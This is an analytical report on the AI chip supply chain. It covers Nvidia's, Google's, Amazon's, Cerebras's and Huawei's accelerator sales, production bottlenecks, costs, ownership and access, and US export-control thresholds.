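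Incomplete disclosure also makes the comparison harder. A failed attempt to train on a new chip usually produces no public model or paper, and the public learned of DeepSeek's trouble with R2 only through the press. Chip makers, however, have an incentive to advertise successes. Chinese developers may also want to stress their use of Ascend, which their government encourages, and say little about Nvidia chips obtained despite export controls. Conversely, a developer that relies partly on TPUs or Trainium may keep quiet about it to protect its bargaining position with Nvidia, so some of the models with no known hardware may have used fewer Nvidia chips than the public record suggests.

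## What production and sales figures say about the bottleneck

Sales figures include chips whose owners never disclose what they train on them. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which counts accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. It does not count chips from Groq or Cerebras, so their contribution must be calculated separately.

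### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Nvidia reports revenue but not how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number. Its *Methodology* splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing among GPU models, using what executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. It assumes an average B200 price of $33,000 to $42,000, so $1 billion of B200 sales could mean 24,000 to 30,000 GPUs.

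Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on this method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Each Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the combined estimate is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents too low, or less than a tenth of Nvidia's total.

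Estimates for other makers involve more guesswork. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue and divides it by a calculated price per chip. For Amazon it relies mainly on one company statement about Trainium2 volumes, and for Huawei on analysts' counts.

In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90% confidence interval is twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. Revisions can be large. In January 2026, Epoch AI's table listed Amazon's sales for the last quarter of 2025 as 388,000 H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that appears to use a later version of the same data, gives 221,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a programming error that set Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025 too high, which caused an undercount of Nvidia's GPUs.

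The comparison also depends on the unit. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on peak dense 8-bit speed, which makes one WSE-3 equal to about 8 H100s. By memory bandwidth, it would equal more than 6,000 H100s, and by memory capacity, about half of one.

### Growth and market shares

The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume, to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* by Epoch AI's Josh You. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between GPU generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin GPUs by the end of July 2026.

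Nvidia's share of all the capacity sold since 2022 fell from 100% in early 2022 to about 65% at the end of 2025, when Google had 18%. Much of this fall occurs because Epoch AI's dataset covers only Nvidia at first, then adds Google in late 2022 and AMD, Amazon and Huawei in 2024. In the first quarter of 2024, Nvidia's cumulative share was 78%, but it would have been 86% without the three makers added that year.

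Shares of each year's new sales are more informative because Epoch AI tracked the same five makers in 2024 and 2025. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 and uses figures from Voronoi for the last quarter of 2025.

| Maker | Share of capacity sold in 2024 | Share of capacity sold in 2025 | Share of all capacity sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 63% | 63% | 65% |
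| Google | 14% | 20% | 18% |
| Amazon | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| AMD | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Huawei | 3% | 4% | 3% |

Nvidia's share of new capacity did not fall between 2024 and 2025. Google's rose six percentage points, while AMD's fell five and Amazon's fell two. Alternative accelerators together rose from 27% of new capacity to 32%, mostly by taking share from AMD's GPUs. The errors in the Amazon and Huawei figures are too large for shifts of one or two points to be meaningful, but Google's gain is probably real.

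Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are also more powerful, so the combined capacity of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. TPUs may not have gained market share, however. If total sales followed the 2.5-fold trend from the end of 2025, they reached about 9 million H100-equivalents in the same quarter, and TPUs made up 22% of the total, the same share as nine months earlier.

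These figures offer little support for the capacity claim. Total growth slowed as alternative accelerators' share rose, but it should have sped up if they had opened up a large new source of supply. Sales figures alone are not enough to rule out that growth would have slowed even more without them.

### Wafers, packaging, memory and power

Each alternative avoids different parts of the supply chain.

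| Input | TPUs and Trainium | Groq's LP30 | Cerebras's WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC wafers | Needed, in the newest generations | Probably avoided, through Samsung | Needed, in the 5-nanometre generation |
| Advanced packaging | Needed | Avoided | Avoided |
| HBM | Needed | Avoided | Avoided |
| Ordinary DRAM | Needed in the servers | Needed in the servers | Needed: 6 TB per system |
| Electric power | About as much per operation as Nvidia's GPUs, or somewhat more | Needed | Several times as much per operation |

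Groq announced in 2023 that Samsung would make its next generation of chips. If Nvidia has kept that arrangement, the LP30 is the only chip in the table that doesn't need a TSMC wafer. But Nvidia sells it for use alongside GPUs, so a complete system still contains HBM and TSMC silicon.

**Wafers.** AI now brings in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Prickett Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). In January 2026, TSMC expected its AI business to grow by 55 to 60% a year until 2030, and in July its CEO, C.C. Wei, said the rate was getting stronger. Computing capacity has been growing by about 150% a year. To sustain that pace if TSMC's AI business grows at the rate forecast in January, chip designers would have to get about 1.6 times as much computing from each dollar they pay TSMC as they did the year before.

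TSMC is also adding four factories in Arizona, which brings its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion. The new factories will make chips at 2 nanometres and below, so they will not produce the 5-nanometre wafers Cerebras uses today. In the second quarter of 2026, 5-nanometre wafers still earned TSMC slightly more revenue than 3-nanometre ones.

TSMC adjusts its customers' requests downward before it builds capacity. Wei joked that he believes every customer's forecast, but "all the truths together is not a truth".

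The four big chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that in about 5% of the group's simulations, the four companies used more HBM than the world produced, which is impossible. This almost never happened for CoWoS, so other companies probably used some packaging capacity.

Some of the remaining HBM did not go into chips straight away. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers outside the four companies took about 38% of the supply, which fits reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling it before American export controls took effect.

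Prices show how the memory shortage spread in 2026. Makers use similar production lines for HBM and ordinary DRAM, so strong demand for one can make the other scarce. The $100,000 that Xie and colleagues added to their cost estimate works out to about $17 per gigabyte across the 6 TB of DRAM in a CS-3 system. That is within the range of $10 to $20 per gigabyte that HBM, normally the more expensive kind, had generally cost by Epoch AI's estimate.

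The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 gigawatts of power as of January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the figure in the tens of gigawatts by July. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 alone are rated at about 2.1 gigawatts in total. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity, so that quarter's sales required over 4 gigawatts of new supply.

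A chip that avoids HBM by using more electricity may only replace a memory shortage with a power shortage. Even cloud companies that arranged their power supply years ahead may not have planned for machines that need several times as much power as GPUs to do the same arithmetic.

### OpenAI's order compared with world supply

OpenAI's contract for 750 megawatts is by far the largest order for wafer-scale processors. At 25 kilowatts for each CS-3, it would cover at most

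750,000 kW ÷ 25 kW = 30,000 wafers.

The true number is probably lower. The systems' servers and cooling also use power, and the newer CS-4 draws 42 to 45 kilowatts per wafer, which would reduce the total to 17,000 or 18,000.

For TSMC, 30,000 wafers is a small order. Delivered evenly from 2026 to 2028, it would come to 2,500 wafers a quarter. TSMC does not publish how many 5-nanometre wafers it makes, but its revenue gives a lower bound. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $1.21 billion from 2-nanometre chips, which had only just gone on sale, and certainly more than that from 5-nanometre chips. At about $20,000 per wafer, the price Xie and colleagues give, $1.21 billion would pay for about 60,000 wafers. OpenAI's order would therefore take up at most 4% of TSMC's 5-nanometre output, and in practice much less.

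Cerebras would need 10,000 wafers a year for OpenAI, far fewer than Nvidia needed for its B200s and B300s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.1 million of these chips in the first nine months of 2025. Each contains two dies of nearly the maximum size, and about 60 such dies fit on a wafer. Nvidia therefore needed at least 69,000 wafers, and about 137,000 if half the dies were unusable.

The order is also small compared with AI's electricity use. It equals at most 7.5% of the 10 gigawatts estimated in January 2026, and under 4% of 20 gigawatts, the lowest figure that "tens of gigawatts" could mean. The share will be smaller when Cerebras delivers the last machines in 2028, unless AI's electricity use stops growing.

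The order is even smaller when measured by arithmetic throughput. Thirty thousand WSE-3s match about 237,000 H100s, and Broadcom ships that much TPU capacity in 11 days at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. Replacing the CS-3s with CS-4s hardly changes the result, because each wafer does more but fewer fit within the 750 megawatts.

Wafer supply is therefore unlikely to be keeping Cerebras small. The company is more likely to be limited by custom parts, its in-house assembly, data-centre space and the number of customers willing to pay for speed. For the same reason, the order has little effect on the worldwide shortage, even if it matters a lot to OpenAI's fastest service.

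### One wafer as a WSE-3 or as GPUs

Nvidia makes the B200 on what TSMC calls a 4-nanometre process, a refinement of the 5-nanometre process that Cerebras uses. This allows a fairly direct comparison of the two companies' output per wafer.

A standard estimate of the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

π × r² ÷ A − 2π × r ÷ √(2A),

where r is the wafer's radius and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With a radius of 150 millimetres and the maximum die area of 858 square millimetres, the result is 82 − 23, or about 60 dies. These would make 30 B200s if every die worked.

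Xie and colleagues say that chips near the maximum size typically have yields "well below 50%", while nearly every Cerebras wafer is usable. Nvidia can still sell a chip with a few faulty units by switching those units off. It is unclear whether the yield figure counts such chips as good, so the table covers a wide range.

| Use of one wafer | B200s | Dense 16-bit PFLOP/s | Dense 8-bit PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
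| GPUs, every die usable | 30 | 68 | 135 |
| GPUs, half usable | 15 | 34 | 68 |
| GPUs, a quarter usable | 7.5 | 17 | 34 |
| WSE-3 | none | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | none | 25 to 31 | 25 to 31 |

At 16 bits, the WSE-3 matches the GPUs only if fewer than about 23% of the GPU dies are usable. The Turbo matches them at 37 to 46%, within the range that Xie and colleagues' remark allows. So the CS-4 may get as much 16-bit arithmetic out of a wafer as Nvidia does, but with a higher clock speed and 42 to 45 kilowatts, while fifteen B200s are rated at 18 kilowatts. At 8 bits, which both training and inference now often use, the GPUs stay ahead unless their yield is very poor.

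Memory bandwidth reverses the ranking: one WSE-3 has about 175 times as much as 15 B200s together.

The comparison also depends on which input is scarce. Nvidia needs advanced packaging and 2.7 TB of HBM to turn the wafer into 15 working GPUs. In 2025, when packaging and HBM were the bottleneck, Nvidia might not have been able to make any more GPUs from an extra wafer, while Cerebras could have turned it into a finished processor. When wafers are the bottleneck, giving one to Cerebras instead of Nvidia usually reduces the world's total arithmetic capacity.

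Even when packaging and HBM are the bottleneck, Cerebras would need very large quantities of other inputs to add much to the supply of AI chips. The five makers in the share table sold about 14.2 million H100-equivalents in 2025. To add 10% to that, Cerebras would have had to build about 180,000 WSE-3s, six times as many as OpenAI's order could include.

| To add 1.4 million H100-equivalents | With WSE-3s | With B200s |
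|---|---|---|
| Processors | 180,000 | 561,000 |
| Wafers, if half of all GPU dies are usable | 180,000 | 37,000 |
| Power for the processors | 4.5 gigawatts | 0.7 gigawatts |
| HBM | none | 101,000 TB |
| Ordinary DRAM in Cerebras's standard set-up | 1.1 million TB | not counted |

HBM takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, but not ten times as much. GPU servers also contain ordinary DRAM, which narrows the gap. Cerebras could also install less DRAM, since its system uses it to store idle KV caches. Still, with today's configuration, building many wafer-scale systems would strain the electricity supply and the same companies that make HBM.

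### Production costs and selling prices

Xie and colleagues estimate that Cerebras pays around $20,000 for a basic wafer, before the extra masks, and not much less for the custom modules that deliver power to it. With cooling, assembly, networking and the memory server, the parts for one system come to $450,000, so the basic wafer is under 5% of the total.

Silicon is a small part of a GPU's price as well. If a wafer costs $20,000 and half of its 60 dies are usable, the two dies in a B200 cost about $1,300. Its 180 GB of HBM would add $1,800 to $3,600 at the earlier prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 in total to produce, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300, and sells for around $37,000 on average.

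The difference is over 80% of the price, more than Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75%. Epoch AI's price probably includes some server components that its production cost figure leaves out. At margins of 75 to 80%, the chip alone would sell for $25,000 to $32,000, still at least four times what it costs to make.

Cerebras has a much smaller margin. If OpenAI's $24.6 billion contract paid for 30,000 systems, each would bring in $820,000, less than twice the cost of its parts. Cerebras also has to pay for data centres, electricity and staff out of that revenue. Revenue per wafer would be higher if Cerebras filled the contract with fewer, faster CS-4s.

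The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices and rated power, except for the WSE-3.

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 | 2.1 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.5 | $10,800 | 1.8 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | $11,700 | 2.3 | $5,000 | 2.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 | 1.3 |
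| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,100 | 1.1 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | $450,000, parts for a complete system | 7.9 | $57,000 | 0.3 |

The prices cover different things. Nvidia's and AMD's include the seller's profit. Google's is what it pays Broadcom, so it excludes Google's own design work and any profit from outside customers. The Cerebras price is for a whole machine, while the others are for the chip alone. If one CS-3 costs as much as 15 GPUs with their share of the rack, the GPUs provide about five times as much 8-bit arithmetic for the money, compared with four times based on the prices in the table.

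### Whether cheaper chips add capacity

Google pays about a third as much as Nvidia's customers for each unit of arithmetic. Whether this lower cost increases the world's total computing power depends on what limits production.

If HBM is the limit and 180 TB of it is available, Nvidia could make 1,000 B200s, which would cost buyers $37 million and provide about 2,530 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Google could use the same memory to make about 940 Ironwood TPUs, which would cost it $11 million and provide about 2,190. Making the TPUs instead of the B200s would let Google keep $26 million that would otherwise go to Nvidia, mostly as profit, but the world would have 14% less capacity.

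If memory, packaging and wafers are plentiful and money is the limit, cheaper chips do add capacity. The $37 million that buys 1,000 B200s would buy about 3,150 TPUs, which together would have almost three times the capacity.

So far, the first case describes the market better. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. If so, makers can sell everything they produce, and a lower price changes who gets the chips but not how many there are. SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs are so cost-effective that customers benefit before turning one on, presumably because Nvidia offers better terms to buyers who could credibly leave. That discount is worth a great deal to the buyer, but it comes entirely out of Nvidia's profit and doesn't increase the number of chips.

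The buyer may not keep the whole saving, either. When several designers compete for the same wafers and memory, suppliers can raise their prices, as the memory makers did in 2026. Suppliers then take part of the profit that Nvidia loses. Over several years this could increase supply, because higher profits give memory makers and TSMC the money and a reason to build factories. But Nvidia can also pay in advance for new factories, so it is unclear whether supply grows faster when the profit goes to Nvidia or to its suppliers.

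Money may be becoming a more important limit. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If these companies have to borrow to build more data centres, cheaper chips would let them build more with the same loans. Broadcom expects demand for AI chips to continue. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* puts Broadcom's fourth-quarter forecast for AI chip revenue at $21.7 billion, about 94 times Cerebras's core revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

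## Who owns the alternatives, and who can use them

So far, cheaper accelerators have mostly changed who gets the computing power, so the claim about access depends on who owns these chips and the terms on which others can use them.

### Owners and users

Five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

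Some published accounts give a lower figure for the hyperscalers. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported "more than 60%" in April. Five days later, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 5%. Removing that excess would raise a 67% share to 71%, so the correction probably explains the difference.

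Frontier model developers often own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five of these developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Capacity in use, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million | Google |
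| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6 million, or 30% of the world's capacity. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used less than a third of what its parent owned. Google rents much of the rest to other firms or uses it for other products, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Ownership figures therefore understate how many companies can use TPUs. But the spare capacity may not last, since Epoch AI expects in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that the top laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

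Ownership of alternative accelerators is more concentrated than ownership of GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers account for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, with the rest going to smaller clouds, other companies and governments. It assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Together, these chips make up 26% of the world's capacity but about 37% of what the hyperscalers own. Their growth may therefore have contributed to the rise in the hyperscalers' share of world capacity from 63% to 71%. Some of that rise could be an artefact, because Epoch AI's data include Amazon's and AMD's chips only from 2024.

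### Designing, buying, renting or paying by the token

A company that wants to use something other than a GPU can get it in four ways.

| Route | Example | Cost | Waiting time | Whom the user then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a chip | OpenAI with Broadcom | Hundreds of millions of dollars before the first chip | Years | TSMC, memory makers, the design partner |
| Buy finished chips | Anthropic's TPUs, G42's wafers | Billions for a frontier fleet | Months to years, plus a data centre | The seller, for software and the next generation |
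| Rent from a cloud | Anthropic's Trainium | More per chip, but no data centre to build | Short if the cloud has chips to spare | The cloud owner, often a competitor |
| Buy tokens | Customers of Cerebras's cloud | Cents to dollars per million tokens | Minutes, if the service is open | The provider's choice of models and limits |

OpenAI's chip shows why few companies can take the first route. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. That is more than 13 times OpenAI's order from Cerebras. Reuters had reported in February 2025 that one version of such a chip could cost $500 million to design, and that software and surrounding parts could double the cost. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other power use,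 10 gigawatts would run 5 million chips, and a $1 billion design would add $200 to the cost of each. A developer that needed only 10,000 chips would spend $100,000 per chip on design alone, almost three times the price of a B200. OpenAI would avoid Nvidia's margin, but Reuters reported that the chip would use TSMC's 3-nanometre process and HBM, so OpenAI would compete with GPU makers for the same supplies.

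Anthropic both buys and rents TPUs. Its October 2025 agreement with Google covered up to a million of the chips and more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that Anthropic would buy 400,000 TPUs in finished racks from Broadcom for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, and rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip. The rent covers several years of buildings, electricity and maintenance, which a buyer has to arrange separately. Anthropic would keep the chips it bought, whereas Google could reassign the rented ones when the lease ended. Anthropic would still need Google's compiler for the chips it owned, and would depend on Google for the next TPU.

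Anthropic limits its dependence on any one supplier by also renting Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic can use each company as leverage in negotiating with the other only because it spends enough to matter to both and has paid for years of work on software that runs on several kinds of chip.

The outside users that get the most TPU capacity are established AI companies. Anthropic already had a frontier model when it signed the 2025 agreement. Meta, which also rents computing from Google according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, is one of the largest owners of GPUs. Even Google does not have enough computing of its own, since it rents some from SpaceX. A small developer therefore has to compete for TPUs with companies that can sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars.

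### Smaller developers and universities

Serving an open-weight model costs far less than training a frontier model. On the earlier estimates, the smallest GPU system that can serve Kimi K3 has eight GB300s and costs about $270,000. The chips alone for a cluster like the one that trained GPT-6 Astra would cost about $3.7 billion, over 13,000 times as much. A small company can therefore run a model that was close to the frontier when it came out, if someone else has paid for the training and released the weights.

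Wafer-scale processors raise the minimum cost of serving a model. Running K3 on 59 wafers would cost about $30 million, more than 100 times as much as the eight GPUs. Most small companies could use wafers only by buying tokens. But Cerebras offered Kimi K2.6 only to selected businesses, and it has trouble meeting OpenAI's demand.

So far, open weights have helped small users more than new kinds of chips have. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure that gives the United States its advantage in chips also gives Chinese models a way to spread. Those models reach customers without requiring new hardware. Apple's laptop processors are a partial exception. Ríos and colleagues describe a growing number of programmers who run smaller models on their own Macs to avoid token fees and the GPU shortage.

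Universities mostly use Nvidia too. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI research papers name particular chips. It projects about 49,000 mentions in 2026, 11% more than in 2025, and finds that Nvidia remains the default. These counts are only a proxy for university use, since companies also publish papers and many papers don't name their hardware. Google gives researchers free time on TPUs, and in 2024 Amazon set aside $110 million of Trainium computing and grants for universities. Such programmes suit academic experiments but provide only a tiny fraction of the computing needed for a frontier training run. In a May report on the chip shortage, the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended more money for the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that provides computing to academics. If money is the main obstacle, alternative chips help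 universities only to the extent that they are cheaper.

### Cerebras's customers in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a state gaining access to AI computing power through wafer-scale processors. Cerebras's 2024 prospectus shows that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, supplied 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. In 2025, 62% of Cerebras's revenue came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, and 24% from G42. Without these customers, Cerebras might not have lasted long enough to sell to OpenAI.

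In return, they got large clusters and help from Cerebras's engineers when Nvidia had long waiting lists. The first clusters were in California, so G42 used them remotely and did not need an export licence. The arrangement produced the Jais models and gave Abu Dhabi experience in training models, but none of these models came close to the frontier. The UAE chose Nvidia's GPUs for its largest project, the Stargate campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and others.

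The Gulf customers remained subject to American oversight even when they bought from a smaller supplier. G42 had also agreed to invest $335 million in Cerebras, and the US government's review of that investment delayed Cerebras's stock-market listing. The government cleared the investment in March 2025, after the two companies changed the terms to give G42 only non-voting shares. Cerebras also needs American licences to ship its machines to the UAE.

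A small supplier's priorities can also change quickly. Cerebras has a contract with OpenAI worth almost 50 times its own 2025 revenue of about $510 million, so its Gulf customers now matter much less to it. Similarly, Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion in February 2025 to Groq, a start-up that offered an alternative to Nvidia. Ten months later, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of its staff, including key people.

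### Huawei's output and China's memory shortage

Chinese developers have the strongest reason to use other chips, because American law bars Nvidia from selling them its best ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the share would be at most 6%.

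Other estimates are similar or lower. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, under what it calls very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2% of American production. CFR and Feith both argue for strict export controls, which gives them a reason to stress China's weakness, but their figures are not far from Epoch AI's.

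HBM is the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI divides the 2026 total by the source of the memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from a stockpile of Samsung parts, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
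| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM, while 34% use foreign HBM. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. The Ascend has therefore separated from the shared supply chain only recently and only in part. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC as well as Korean memory.

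Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage. The 950PR handles prefill, so Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode. Huawei also shrank the dies from 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would lose too many large dies to defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

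More memory alone would not close the gap. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it would produce about 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in HBM would shrink to 11-fold, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow to ninefold, leaving a gap in total computing power of about 100-fold. The gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, would fall from 71-fold to 32-fold. These projections depend on how quickly CXMT can expand. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

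A single lab can still build a large cluster if it gets a big enough share of the chips. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the chip's 2026 production. The site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Both accounts rely on people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them.

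The chips would match about 80,000 H100s, compared with around 250,000 for the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra. If they ran at 30% of their peak 16-bit rate, as Huawei's did for Pangu Ultra MoE, a three-month run would reach about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a fifth of the rough estimate for Astra, and the run would come more than a year later. DeepSeek could still train a strong model by training for longer, using 8-bit numbers or finding more efficient methods, but it would have much less computing power than the leaders.

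Existing Ascend sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts this at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

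Differences in spending and software widen the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, because Chinese chips come with unstable and poorly documented software. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. But a shortage of Western chips may also speed up improvement, because Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend will find its faults, and many publish their models and methods, which helps Huawei fix the software.

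China is much closer to independence in serving models. DeepSeek reportedly serves V4 on Ascend chips, at prices well below those of comparable American models. As Ríos and colleagues point out, nobody outside the company can tell whether the low price comes from cheap chips, from DeepSeek's efficiency or from subsidies.

### Wafer-scale processors on older processes

A wafer-scale processor needs no HBM, tolerates manufacturing defects and doesn't require the newest process, so it might suit China. TSMC made Cerebras's first wafer on a 16-nanometre process and its second on a 7-nanometre one, and SMIC can now make 7-nanometre-class chips. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have worked on a related idea, joining many small chips into one very large processor. In 2023 they described a 16-chip prototype with 256 cores, made on a 22-nanometre process, and proposed extending the design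 to 100 chips. The prototype used general-purpose cores and was far too small to serve a large language model.

Whether China would gain from such a design depends on whether it needs more compute or more memory bandwidth from each wafer. By the formula used earlier for B200s, about 143 of the Ascend 950's dies fit on one wafer. If half are usable, they make about 35 chips at two dies per chip, with as much compute as about 18 H100s. A wafer-scale processor like the WSE-2 would match only about 4 H100s, but it would have about 20,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The 35 chips, if they were the 950DT type, would have 140 TB/s and would need scarce HBM.

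For training and prefill, Huawei does better by cutting the wafer into individual chips and attaching ordinary memory, as it does with the 950PR. A wafer-scale processor would make sense for fast decode if SMIC had spare wafers and a Chinese company could solve the power, cooling and software problems that took Cerebras years.

### Which chips the export rules cover

American export rules do not single out GPUs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure is

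total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number,

counted at the dense rate. The highest of the thresholds listed in PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* is 4,800. A B200 scores 36,000, a Trainium2 about 10,700 and a WSE-3 about 250,000, so the rules cover all three.

A second measure, performance density, divides this score by the chip's area in square millimetres. It is meant to cover small, powerful chips that a buyer could combine. The WSE-3 scores about 5.4, just below the highest density threshold of 5.92, while a B200 scores about 21. The low density doesn't exempt the WSE-3, because its total score is more than 50 times the limit.

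A smaller SRAM chip might escape the rules, however. A chip with the same design as the WSE-3 but an area of 290 square millimetres would score just under 1,600, the lowest threshold for total performance. It would contain about 25 billion transistors, below the 30 billion at which another part of the rules applies. Yet its memory bandwidth would be about 130 TB/s, 16 times that of a B200. The separate limit on memory bandwidth applies to HBM, which this chip wouldn't have. Each chip would hold under 0.3 GB, so a buyer would need about 130 to store Llama 3 70B at 4 bits, and about 5,800 for Kimi K3. A system of that size would be hard to build, but Groq's machines already combine hundreds of chips in this way.

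The thresholds therefore measure arithmetic much better than decode speed. BIS can correct for this by restricting individual chips. In April 2025, the US government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip with high memory bandwidth that Nvidia had designed to stay below the limits on arithmetic. BIS could also require licences for a small SRAM chip once it became aware of one.

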